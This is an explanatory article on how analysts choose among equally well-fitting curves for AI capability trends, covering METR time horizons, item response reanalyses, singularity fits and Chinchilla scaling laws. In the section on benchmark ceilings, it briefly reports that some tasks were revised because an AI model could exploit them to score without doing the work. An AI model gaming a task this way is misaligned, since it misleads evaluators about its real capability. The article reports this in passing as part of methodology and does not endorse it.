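# How analysts choose among statistically equivalent models of AI benchmark results and capability scaling

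## What it means for several models to fit equally well

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come from fitting curves to past measurements of AI systems. An analyst picks a type of curve, or functional form, such as a straight line or an exponential. The analyst then adjusts the curve's parameters, the numbers that determine its exact path, until it passes close to the measurements. Reading off the curve's value at a later date or larger scale than those measured is called extrapolation. Statisticians call the fitted curve, together with its assumptions about error, a model. Engineers also call an AI system a model, so "AI model" is a clearer name for the system.

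Several functional forms often fit the same measurements about equally well but give different predictions outside the measured range. The choice among them can change a forecast by years, and analysts cannot make it from the quality of the fit alone.

### What analysts fit curves to

The most familiar data are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A score is the percentage that an AI model gets right. It cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a rising curve through the scores has to flatten or stop somewhere.

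Developers of language models also track loss, a measure of how badly an AI model predicts text. A scaling law is a formula that links loss to the AI model's size, its training data or its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Developers fit the formula to a scaling ladder, a series of smaller training runs, and use it to estimate the result of a large run before paying for it. Formulas that give the same results across the ladder can give different estimates for the large run.

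Time horizons take more explaining, because nobody observes one directly. They come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose staff build them in two steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, and ran each AI model about eight times on each task. For every AI model separately, they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve, to the chance of success:

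p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h and β are the parameters. When t equals h, the AI model should succeed half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an AI model whose horizon is one hour succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each AI model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is an exponential trend, with a constant doubling time. They found a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates enter only at this step. The success curves don't use them, so the first step does not build exponential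 growth into the horizons. The analyst therefore chooses a shape twice, once for how success falls with task length and again for how horizons grow with time, and in either case several shapes can fit equally well.

### Equivalent models and tied models

Models can fit equally well in two quite different senses. In the stricter sense, called strict equivalence, two models imply the same probability distribution for any data that could ever arrive. For example, Nguyen and Fithian write METR's curve above with the log-odds of success equal to α − β log t. The formulas look different, but if α equals β log h, they give the same probability for every task, so no experiment could favour one of them.

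A less obvious case arises in Nguyen and Fithian's own model, which estimates a hidden difficulty for each task from how AI models perform on it. The probability of success depends on the gap between an AI model's ability and the task's difficulty. Stretching or shifting the whole difficulty scale, and adjusting the other parameters to match, leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale's units or zero point. Nguyen and Fithian set these by convention, making the scale agree with the logarithm of human time at the shortest and longest tasks. Any other convention would give the same time horizons.

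Two models are statistically tied when the difference in their fit is too small for the available data to resolve. They still make different claims about the world, and their predictions will diverge somewhere, typically where nobody has data yet.

In a March research note, METR (2026) refitted the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the AI model with the longest measured horizon, using about a dozen alternatives to the standard logistic success curve. METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks, and measured the error on the family left out. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all AI models did best. A group of other curves followed with similar scores, including the original logistic, a Weibull curve borrowed from survival analysis and a local smoother with no fixed formula. Yet across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon for Opus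 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Estimates for other AI models varied less, because more of the tasks were too hard for them, which constrained the upper end of their curves.

More data can separate models that merely tie on the current data, but not models that are strictly equivalent. Causal inference has a confusing case in between, in which several causal accounts may imply exactly the same pattern of observations, so an experiment would separate them but further observation would not. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, compares ties among predictive models to this problem but calls the analogy inexact. For AI trends, the difference is helpful because waiting brings new points at later dates, where tied curves differ, though people want the forecast before then.

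### Why AI trend data produce ties

The trends are fitted to few data points. When METR (2026) moved to an enlarged suite of 228 tasks in January, it estimated the trend from 11 frontier AI models, meaning those at the leading edge when they were released, compared with 17 under the old suite. Kwa and colleagues had seven models for the faster trend they suspected from 2024 onward.

The uncertainty on each point is also large. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. For Opus 4.6, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The strongest AI models solve most of the suite, so they fail too few tasks to put an upper bound on their horizons. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take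 a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

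Repeated runs of one AI model on one task are correlated, so eight runs provide much less information than eight independent observations. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

Not all of this error affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated between AI models, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every horizon at once. They are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. That is reasonable, but the slope can also change with the choice of tasks. With the new suite, METR's doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

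Even with better measurements, some curves would be hard to separate for a purely mathematical reason. Let E be the value of an exponential trend at some date. A logistic trend with ceiling K that starts out along the same path has the value

E / (1 + E/K)

When the exponential is at a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic is only 9% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling the gap is a third. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it, so a gap of a third would not be detectable from a single AI model like that. While the exponential is far below the ceiling, changing the ceiling hardly moves the logistic, and the fit is almost the same with a ceiling of a hundred hours as with one of ten thousand. METR gives this as one of its reasons for not fitting a logistic to the horizons, because small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes".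 Analysts who fit four trend shapes to METR's data could not choose among them by how well they fit.

METR's capability scores can also be described in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, redrew a METR chart of these scores with several different trend lines. METR had argued that a one-off jump did not fully explain the recent scores. dprkay left out Anthropic's Sonnet models and drew a jump when the company's Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. dprkay thought this matched the points quite well, but judged the fit by eye without testing it, and almost none of the underlying data are public.

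### The Rashomon set

In a 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four accounts of the same murder yield no single truth. Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Each is satisfied after running the standard checks, but they reach different conclusions about how nature works.

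Later writers formalized the Rashomon effect as the Rashomon set, which can sometimes be computed. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the models that perform about as well as the best ones in a given class. The formal definition requires a class of models, a loss that measures misfit, and a tolerance ε (epsilon). The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves.

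The set depends on the class of curves considered and on ε. A curve outside the class is left out of the set, however well it would fit. If ε is smaller than the difference that chance alone could produce between two fits, noise determines which curve is selected. If ε is much larger than that, the set includes many curves that plainly miss the data. Rudin and colleagues argue that noise also enlarges the set, because it makes the loss uncertain, so analysts cannot rank models by it.

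Models in the same Rashomon set can differ a great deal in how they make predictions. Rudin and colleagues compared seven kinds of model for predicting default in a data set of loan applicants. Their accuracies ranged only from about 70% to 74%, each with an error of about two percentage points. But scrambling one variable, a measure of how much revolving credit an applicant was using, raised the loss of the logistic regression by 23% and did not change the loss of another, slightly more accurate model.

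D'Amour reports a larger, similar study covering image classifiers, medical imaging, language systems and clinical risk prediction. He and 39 colleagues trained several versions of each system that usually differed only in their random starting values. The versions did almost equally well on the ordinary test, but their results varied far more on "stress tests", such as pixelated images or a different type of medical camera, sometimes ten times as much. Extrapolating a trend curve is like a stress test, because a good fit within the range of the data puts very little constraint on what happens outside it. If anything, the problem is worse for AI trends, since D'Amour's team could use a large test set to confirm that the versions performed almost equally well, while a trend analyst has only a dozen or so data points.

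### One benchmark and three curves

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 30% in a year. Three curves could describe this rise: a straight line that stops at 100%, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, and a Gompertz curve with the same ceiling. The logistic and Gompertz curves are both S-shaped, but growth begins to slow at 50% of the ceiling in the logistic and at 37% in the Gompertz.

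Each curve becomes a straight line after the right transformation of the score y, written as a fraction. For every curve, the analyst transforms the two scores, takes the difference as the yearly step, adds that step for each further year, and undoes the transformation.

For the straight line there is nothing to transform. The step is 20 points a year.

The logistic model uses the log-odds transformation, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 10% becomes −2.197 and 30% becomes −0.847, an increase of 1.350 in one year. Adding 1.350 for the next year gives 0.503, or 62%, and adding it again gives 1.852, or 86%. A score of 90% corresponds to 2.197, so the curve takes (2.197 + 0.847) / 1.350, or about 2.3 years, to reach it from the second point.

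A Gompertz curve becomes a straight line when each score y is transformed to −ln(−ln y). Scores of 10% and 30%, measured a year apart, become −0.834 and −0.186, a rise of 0.648 per year. Extending the line gives 0.463 and 1.111 for the next two years, which convert back to 53% and 72%. The curve reaches 90%, or 2.250 on the transformed scale, about 3.8 years after the second score.

| Curve | One year later | Two years later | Years from second point to 90% |
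|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50% | 70% | 3.0 |
| Logistic | 62% | 86% | 2.3 |
| Gompertz | 53% | 72% | 3.8 |

All three pass exactly through both points, so their loss is zero and they belong to the Rashomon set even at ε = 0. A curve with two free parameters can generally pass through any two points, so a perfect fit is little evidence for a model when there are few points.

The order of the curves depends on the forecast horizon. The Gompertz is ahead of the straight line after one year and after two, but it reaches 90% last, nine months after the line. A third measurement may not help analysts choose between them. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points because of chance in which questions are included. That is precise enough to cast doubt on either the logistic or the line, which differ by 12 points after a year, but not to distinguish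 the line from the Gompertz, which differ by three. Distinguishing those two would take roughly 900 questions, and the gap is no wider a year later.

Analysts also choose the ceiling. A test with wrong answer keys or impossible tasks has a highest attainable score below 100%, and nobody knows exactly where it lies. Such faults are fairly common. In its January revision, METR dropped 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an AI model could easily exploit the task to score without doing the work. Exploitable tasks raise scores, so not all faults lower them. Suppose that a tenth of the questions in the example are faulty and the ceiling is 90%. The logistic through the same two points now gives 60% and 80% for the next two years and never reaches 90%. With a ceiling of 95%, it reaches 90% after 2.7 years, compared with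 2.3 years for a ceiling of 100%.

Scores of 10% and 30% give almost no information about which ceiling is right, so the analyst has to use outside information to choose one. One of METR's alternative success curves caps the chance of success at 99.5%, even on trivial tasks. The figure was inspired by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, but METR writes that the exact value "was not carefully considered".

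### What should break a tie

Analysts can agree on all of this and still disagree about how to break a tie. Some use held-out prediction, which means hiding part of the data, fitting each curve to the rest, and keeping the curve that comes closest to the hidden part. Others keep the simplest trend, which for time horizons is usually the exponential, until the data rule it out. Those who distrust a curve without a mechanism look for the functional form that follows from a causal account of what drives AI progress, such as growth in computing power. Many people with long experience of the field rely on expert judgement, including tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully state as rules. Some don't choose a model and instead report the prediction envelope, the range of forecasts made by all the fits in the Rashomon set.

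## Trend curves for AI time horizons that the data cannot separate

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed METR's results task by task and fitted four trend curves to results for AI models released up to December 2025. The curves were similar over the past data, but their average dates for a 125-year time horizon spanned more than two and a half years, and one curve almost never reached it.

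METR first estimates each AI model's time horizon, then fits a trend to the estimates. Moss fitted the task results and the trend together, so that uncertainty about each AI model's ability carries into the forecast.

### How the item response model works

Moss borrowed the method from educational testing. A raw exam score depends on which questions happened to be on the exam, so testers use item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The two-parameter version, a standard tool since the 1960s, gives each student one number, an ability, and each question two, a difficulty and a discrimination. In the reanalysis AI models take the place of students and tasks take the place of questions. An AI model with ability θ completes a task with difficulty b and discrimination a with probability

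p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance changes around that point. If the AI model's ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time when a = 1 and 95% of the time when a = 3. Results on a task with low discrimination are weak evidence of which AI models are strong. METR's own curve also has a slope, but it is a property of the AI model rather than the task.

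Ability and difficulty have no natural units. Moss supplied them by tying each task's difficulty to t, the time it takes a person:

b = c + k log t + a random amount

The numbers c and k are the same for every task. The random amount lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which METR's curve does not allow. These differences turned out to be large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder is as hard as a typical task about 23 times as long.

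The 50% time horizon h is the length at which a task of average difficulty exactly matches the AI model's ability. Setting c + k log h equal to θ gives

log h = (θ − c) / k

Every unit of ability therefore adds the same amount to the logarithm of the horizon, so a linear trend in ability is an exponential trend in the horizon. Below, "linear" always refers to ability. Moss's linear fit has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data) of 3.7 to 5.1 months. METR's estimate of 131 days is also about 4.3 months. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

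### Four curves for ability

The linear curve for ability has two free parameters, a level and a slope. The quadratic curve adds a squared term, so ability grows by more each year. The doubling time of the horizon therefore keeps shrinking, which makes the trend superexponential. A power law leaves the exponent on time free. An exponent of one gives the linear curve, a larger one gives superexponential growth, and a smaller one gives growth slower than exponential. The saturating curve is S-shaped and levels off at a maximum ability, which also limits the horizon.

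Moss scored the fits on how well each predicts results left out of the fitting, and the scores differed by at most about six points. The average squared gap between the predicted chance and the outcome was 0.067 for all four. The dates below are the mean forecasts for reaching a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used a horizon of about 125 years as a marker for AI that can fully automate coding.

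| Ability curve | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

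The linear row is easy to check by hand. A horizon of 125 years is 1,500 times a horizon of one month, which is 10.6 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that takes 45 months from September 2028, ending in June 2032, within a month of the date in the table.

The linear and quadratic dates differ by 10 months at the nearer threshold and 31 months at the farther one. The longest tasks in METR's suite take a person about 30 hours. At 2,000 working hours to a year, 125 years is more than 8,000 times as long, so nearly all of the path to that threshold lies outside the data. Each interval also assumes that its own curve is correct, so any single row understates the uncertainty. The linear and quadratic intervals each exclude the other curve's mean.

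The scores, which differ by only six points, measure how well each curve predicts one left-out result at a time. An AI model's other results already give a good estimate of its ability, so the trend's shape has little effect on the prediction. This near-tie therefore shows that task results for known AI models cannot separate the curves, but it is weaker evidence of how well each curve would predict the next AI model to be released.

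The estimated exponent in the power-law fit was above one, and Moss concluded that within that family the data do not support growth slower than exponential. But the saturating curve fits equally well, because the lower half of an S-curve also bends upwards and can match an accelerating trend before it flattens. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a sigmoid directly to METR's horizons and places the recent points on its near-straight middle part.

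Moss chose these four curves partly for convenience, calling the quadratic "somewhat arbitrary" and including the saturating curve "because, well, why not?" Forecasters who favour superexponential growth do not claim that the fit settles the question either. One of them, replying in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, wrote that the evidence so far "doesn't distinguish much between the two hypotheses" and gave conceptual reasons for favouring superexponential growth instead.

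### Why the data said nothing about a singularity

Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, a date at which the time horizon becomes infinite. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst gives each possible date a prior probability, and the data raise the probability of dates that fit well and lower the rest. Here the posterior, the distribution after the data, barely differed from the prior, so the estimated singularity date depended mostly on the analyst's prior.

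A small calculation shows how this can happen. One simple curve with a singularity at date T is

h = A / (T − t)^q

where t is now the calendar date, and A and q are free parameters. Take two such curves, one with its singularity in September 2029 and one in September 2034. Give them the same horizon in September 2024, the average release date in Moss's data, and the same growth rate at that moment, a doubling every 4.3 months. By December 2025, when the data end, the curve with the earlier singularity is only about 22% higher. METR's interval for a single strong AI model runs from about half the estimate to twice it. An analyst can shrink the 22% further by adjusting A and q, and so the data fit a singularity in 2029 about as well as one in 2034.

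Moss wrote of the choice of curve, "Your priors rule here." Yet AI coding tools chose the priors for the reanalysis. Moss thought they looked reasonable but did not test how other priors would change the forecasts, reasoning that the data set is large and the effect should be small. That reasoning is fair for task difficulty, which is estimated from thousands of runs, but the shape of the trend depends on a couple of dozen AI models at most.

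### Older results and a bend in 2024

Thomas Kwa of METR, the lead author of the original time-horizon paper, objected that Moss's comparison used only results from METR's enlarged task suite and left out useful earlier measurements, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa thought that most of the curves would fit the earlier trend badly, and guessed that the linear curve and a slightly superlinear power law would fit best over the whole range. This was a good objection, since curves that bend differently should be easier to tell apart over a longer period.

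Moss merged the old and new data and fitted the four curves again. The scores now differed by at most about three points, so the extra years of data still did not separate the curves. All four smooth curves fit poorly around a kink in the merged data, shortly before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024. Moss preferred to use only the newer data, partly because points from before the kink are of doubtful value for forecasting.

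Four curves that share a flaw can fit equally well even when another curve would fit better. Korenblit, a data science student, therefore fitted a broken line, which Moss had wanted to try but skipped because the computation took too long. The best break fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before. A method that divides weight between models according to how well they predict gave the broken line 64% of the weight against the straight line. Korenblit said the two fit almost equally well and called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

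The broken line, an exponential that sped up once in 2024, and a superexponential curve both have shorter doubling times at the end of the data than at the beginning. The broken line forecasts a constant doubling time from now on, while the superexponential curve forecasts one that keeps shrinking. An analyst who adds early data to test for acceleration may therefore detect only the 2024 break.

Korenblit also modelled the error in the human times. Moss had treated these times as exactly known and warned that all the credible intervals were therefore too narrow. Here there was enough data to distinguish the candidate distributions for the spread of human times, because many people had been timed on the same tasks. By the same kind of predictive score, a heavy-tailed distribution was 122 points better than the Weibull distribution Moss had suggested and 67 points better than the more usual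 log-normal.

More time-horizon measurements would help identify the trend, but Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The current task suite can no longer give good measurements of the horizons that would best separate the four curves.

### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Moss's conversion from ability to horizon depends on difficulty rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. If that relationship is curved, a linear trend in ability becomes a curved trend in the logarithm of the horizon.

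Moss checked the assumption and found little curvature. *BRIDGE* (2026), which fits a two-parameter item response model to several benchmarks together, also found a straight line and used it to estimate that the horizon doubles about every six months. Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship take any rising shape and found that, for AI models, difficulty hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

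The flat stretch may explain some of the kink in 2024, though nobody has shown how much. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, at the lower end of the stretch. Steady gains in ability would carry later AI models through it quickly, and their horizons would jump without any jump in ability. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution more generally, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which these methods were built.

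Unequal difficulty also led to a dispute over the 80% horizon, which Moss said could mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI model completes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The marginal horizon is the length at which it completes a randomly chosen task of that length 80% of the time. The two are equal at 50% success, but at 80% the unusually hard tasks make the marginal horizon shorter, by roughly a factor of ten in Moss's fit. Moss concluded that METR's published 80% figures were too high by about that factor.

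Kwa replied that METR's curve uses every run at a given length, including those on hard tasks, so its figure is already closer to the marginal horizon. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a separate Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons were about twice METR's, not a tenth of them. He thought the gap between his results and Moss's probably arose because many task lengths are guesses, made without anyone finishing the task. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both a guess and a timing, only 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss's model treats the errors in these guesses as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Moss agreed that this would account for the gap.

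The choice between the typical and marginal definitions affects forecast dates less than horizon levels. Under the linear curve, the 80%-success time horizon reaches 125 years in December 2032 with the typical definition and in August 2034 with the marginal one, a delay of 20 months. The delay is 10 months under the quadratic curve and 12 under the power law. All three delays are smaller than the gap between the dates from the linear and quadratic curves.

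### The curve from task length to success

Before fitting a trend, METR has to convert passes and failures into a time horizon, and the data cannot separate some of the ways to do that either. Barry's METR research note of 20 March 2026 explains why.

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models sometimes fail them, and each failure adds a large penalty to the fit. A shallower curve reduces that penalty, so these failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR's formula makes the 80% horizon equal to h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and about a tenth when β = 0.6.

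The method for estimating time horizons needs checking because it can lower a model's 50% horizon, the headline number, when the model does better. Barry showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

He tried about a dozen alternatives. Some kept the logistic curve but gave all AI models the same slope, capped the chance of success just below 100%, or allowed repeated runs on a task to succeed or fail together. Others replaced it with a Weibull curve or a Cauchy curve, which predicts many more failures on easy tasks. He also fitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares, which penalizes confident mistakes less, and used four methods with no fixed formula, including a rolling average. He spent little time tuning each one and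 warned that some might contain mistakes. For Opus 4.6, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%, and at each level they shifted mostly in one direction. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

According to Barry, the shared-slope logistic predicted left-out tasks best because estimating a separate slope for every AI model adds noise that outweighs the benefit. When Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, the shared slope beat METR's original curve on 11 of 12 measures. They then improved on it by using a flexible curve, shared by all AI models, for how difficulty rises with task length. METR's own flexible curves had done worse, probably because each AI model got a separate one. Pooling data across AI models seems to improve predictions more than the choice of formula does.

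Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also mistakenly included a regularization penalty on the square of each slope. The penalty discouraged large slopes, so it made every curve too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong AI models and tended to lower it for weak ones, so the error would have made the trend look steeper than it was. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Barry then tested whether a penalty that pulled slopes towards their average would work better than one that pulled them towards zero. Predictions kept improving as he made the new penalty stronger, and an infinitely strong one would give every model the same slope.

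Barry nevertheless thought that the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals, which come largely from resampling the tasks, often reach a factor of two in each direction. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when he removed them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the horizons of most other AI models changed by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from five tasks about optimizing machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspected that the drop only showed how much a few tasks can matter.

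Errors in the task lengths account for part of the disagreement between curves. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses within a factor of four. He added extra noise to the lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The adjusted 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes with the standard logistic, 7 hours 51 minutes with the shared slope and 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull. These estimates are within about 15% of each other, much closer than before the adjustment. The method is itself an extrapolation, and Barry put the plausible reduction anywhere between nothing and 60%.

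These corrections affect the trend because they change some horizons proportionally more than others. The noise adjustment made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, and the choice of success curve also matters most for the strongest AI models. Lowering Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes removes about two-thirds of a doubling, or nearly three months of growth at the 4.3-month doubling time. The newest points also have the most influence on whether the trend seems to be speeding up, so an analyst who sees a bend there has to check whether the choice of success curve caused it.

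### A hyperbolic fit that was reversed

In 2025, after METR had measured OpenAI's GPT-5, a LessWrong contributor argued that horizons were heading for a singularity, by analogy with physical quantities that grow without limit as a system approaches a critical point. The contributor fitted the singularity formula given above, with several values of q, and compared it with an exponential. Even with q = 1, the singularity formula's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. The fitted singularity dates were November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3.

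Another contributor read the code and found that it had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the two curves' errors in the horizons themselves. Either fitting method is legitimate alone. A fit to logarithms gives a 10% miss the same weight at every horizon, whereas a fit to raw values gives the most weight to misses on the longest horizons. A 10% miss is 0.6 minutes on a six-minute horizon and 12 minutes on a two-hour one, so once squared, the second counts 400 times as much in a raw fit. Because the exponential was fitted using one measure of error and judged by another, it was bound to look bad on the latest and longest horizons.

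With the original code, the total error was 1.29 for the exponential and 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2. When the critic fitted both to the raw horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. Fitting the hyperbola to logarithms raised its error to about 6.9, much higher than that of either exponential fit. The first contributor accepted the correction and edited the post to say so.

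In the original results, the hyperbola's error kept falling as q increased to about 40, but the contributor had stopped at q = 3 because critical exponents in physics are usually close to one. With a very large q and a very distant singularity, the formula approaches an exponential, so the hyperbola fitted better as it became more like an exponential.

The critic endorsed an exponential only as a decent choice for short-term forecasts. An exponential of an exponential looked almost the same on the chart and had a very similar error, but it predicted much faster growth. An S-shaped curve, which has four parameters where the plain exponential has two, had a lower error and predicted much slower growth.

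## Scaling laws that fit alike and predict differently

Developers who fit scaling laws train the models themselves, choose each one's size, and often have over a hundred results, whereas analysts who fit trends to time horizons have a couple of dozen AI models and can't choose when they are released. Developers still end up with fits that are almost equally good but whose estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differ, sometimes by a factor of ten or a hundred.

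### The formula and how developers fit it

The most popular formula comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger language model and more training text. The formula is named after Chinchilla, the language model they trained on the answer:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the values the language model learns in training), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training text. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the extra loss from limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.35, for instance, doubling N cuts the second term by about a fifth. The analyst fits five constants: E, A, α, B and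 β.

Hoffmann and colleagues fit their scaling law by comparing the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, so each error is roughly a percentage. They add up the errors with a Huber loss, which squares errors below 0.001 (about 0.1%) and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. This keeps a single bad run from dominating the fit.

An optimizer called L-BFGS then adjusts the constants until no small change lowers the total. The total has many low points, and the one the optimizer reaches depends on where it starts. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore started it from each of 4,500 combinations on a grid and kept the best result. This procedure doesn't show how much lower the total could have gone, or whether very different constants fit nearly as well.

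### How the floor and the exponent trade off

A formula with one input shows how different constants can fit the same data similarly well. Let the loss be L = E + A x^(−a), where x is the training compute in units of the smallest run. The runs range from x = 1 to x = 100. One analyst fits E = 2.0, A = 2.0 and a = 0.20, and another fits E = 1.587, A = 2.413 and a = 0.15.

| Compute x | Loss with E = 2.0, a = 0.20 | Loss with E = 1.587, a = 0.15 |
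|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 30,000 | 2.25 | 2.10 |

The curves agree at both ends of the ladder and differ by about 1% in the middle. Lowering the whole second curve by half a percent would keep it within about half a percent of the first throughout. The second curve has a lower floor, so more of its loss is reducible, but its smaller exponent means that this part shrinks more slowly as compute grows. Over a hundredfold range of compute, the two effects nearly cancel.

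At x = 30,000, which is 300 times the largest run, the predicted losses differ by 7%. The compute needed to reach a given loss differs much more, because both curves are so flat by then that even a small fall in loss takes a great deal of compute. The first curve needs nearly six times as much compute as the second to reach a loss of 2.25 (x = 30,000 against about 5,250). The second curve reaches a loss of 2.0 at about x = 130,000, and the first never does.

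### Near-best fits on synthetic and real ladders

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for this problem in the formulas and data that developers use. They call it a Rashomon effect because many settings of the constants give nearly the lowest possible fitting loss.

Their clearest case is a synthetic one that they designed to be ambiguous. They generated ten losses for training compute between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) from a curve that falls with an exponent of 0.47 up to about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP and 0.33 beyond that, then added 2% random noise. They fitted the one-input formula twice, starting the optimizer once near each half of the curve. The two fitting losses differed by less than 0.12%, and the better one was within 0.02% of the lowest possible. Yet at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the largest run, the two fits implied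 a 74.6-fold difference in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

Mlodozeniec and Frei also computed the full range of predictions at that scale from all fits within 1% of the optimum, and the predicted loss ran from 0.120 to 0.239. The curve that generated the data has no floor, and its loss at that scale is about 0.045, well below the entire range. A formula with a single exponent can match a curve that bends in this way only by including a floor, which then keeps every forecast too high. Such a range therefore covers the disagreement among fits of one functional form, and the true value can fall outside it if that form is wrong.

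They next took four ladders from published work: 123 runs from the Chinchilla study, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 149 on the public data set DCLM, and 81 from the open project Delphi. For each ladder, they ran the standard routine from 3,125 starting points and recorded its fitting loss. They searched for other settings that fitted at least as well and gave the highest or lowest prediction at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. The two extreme fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

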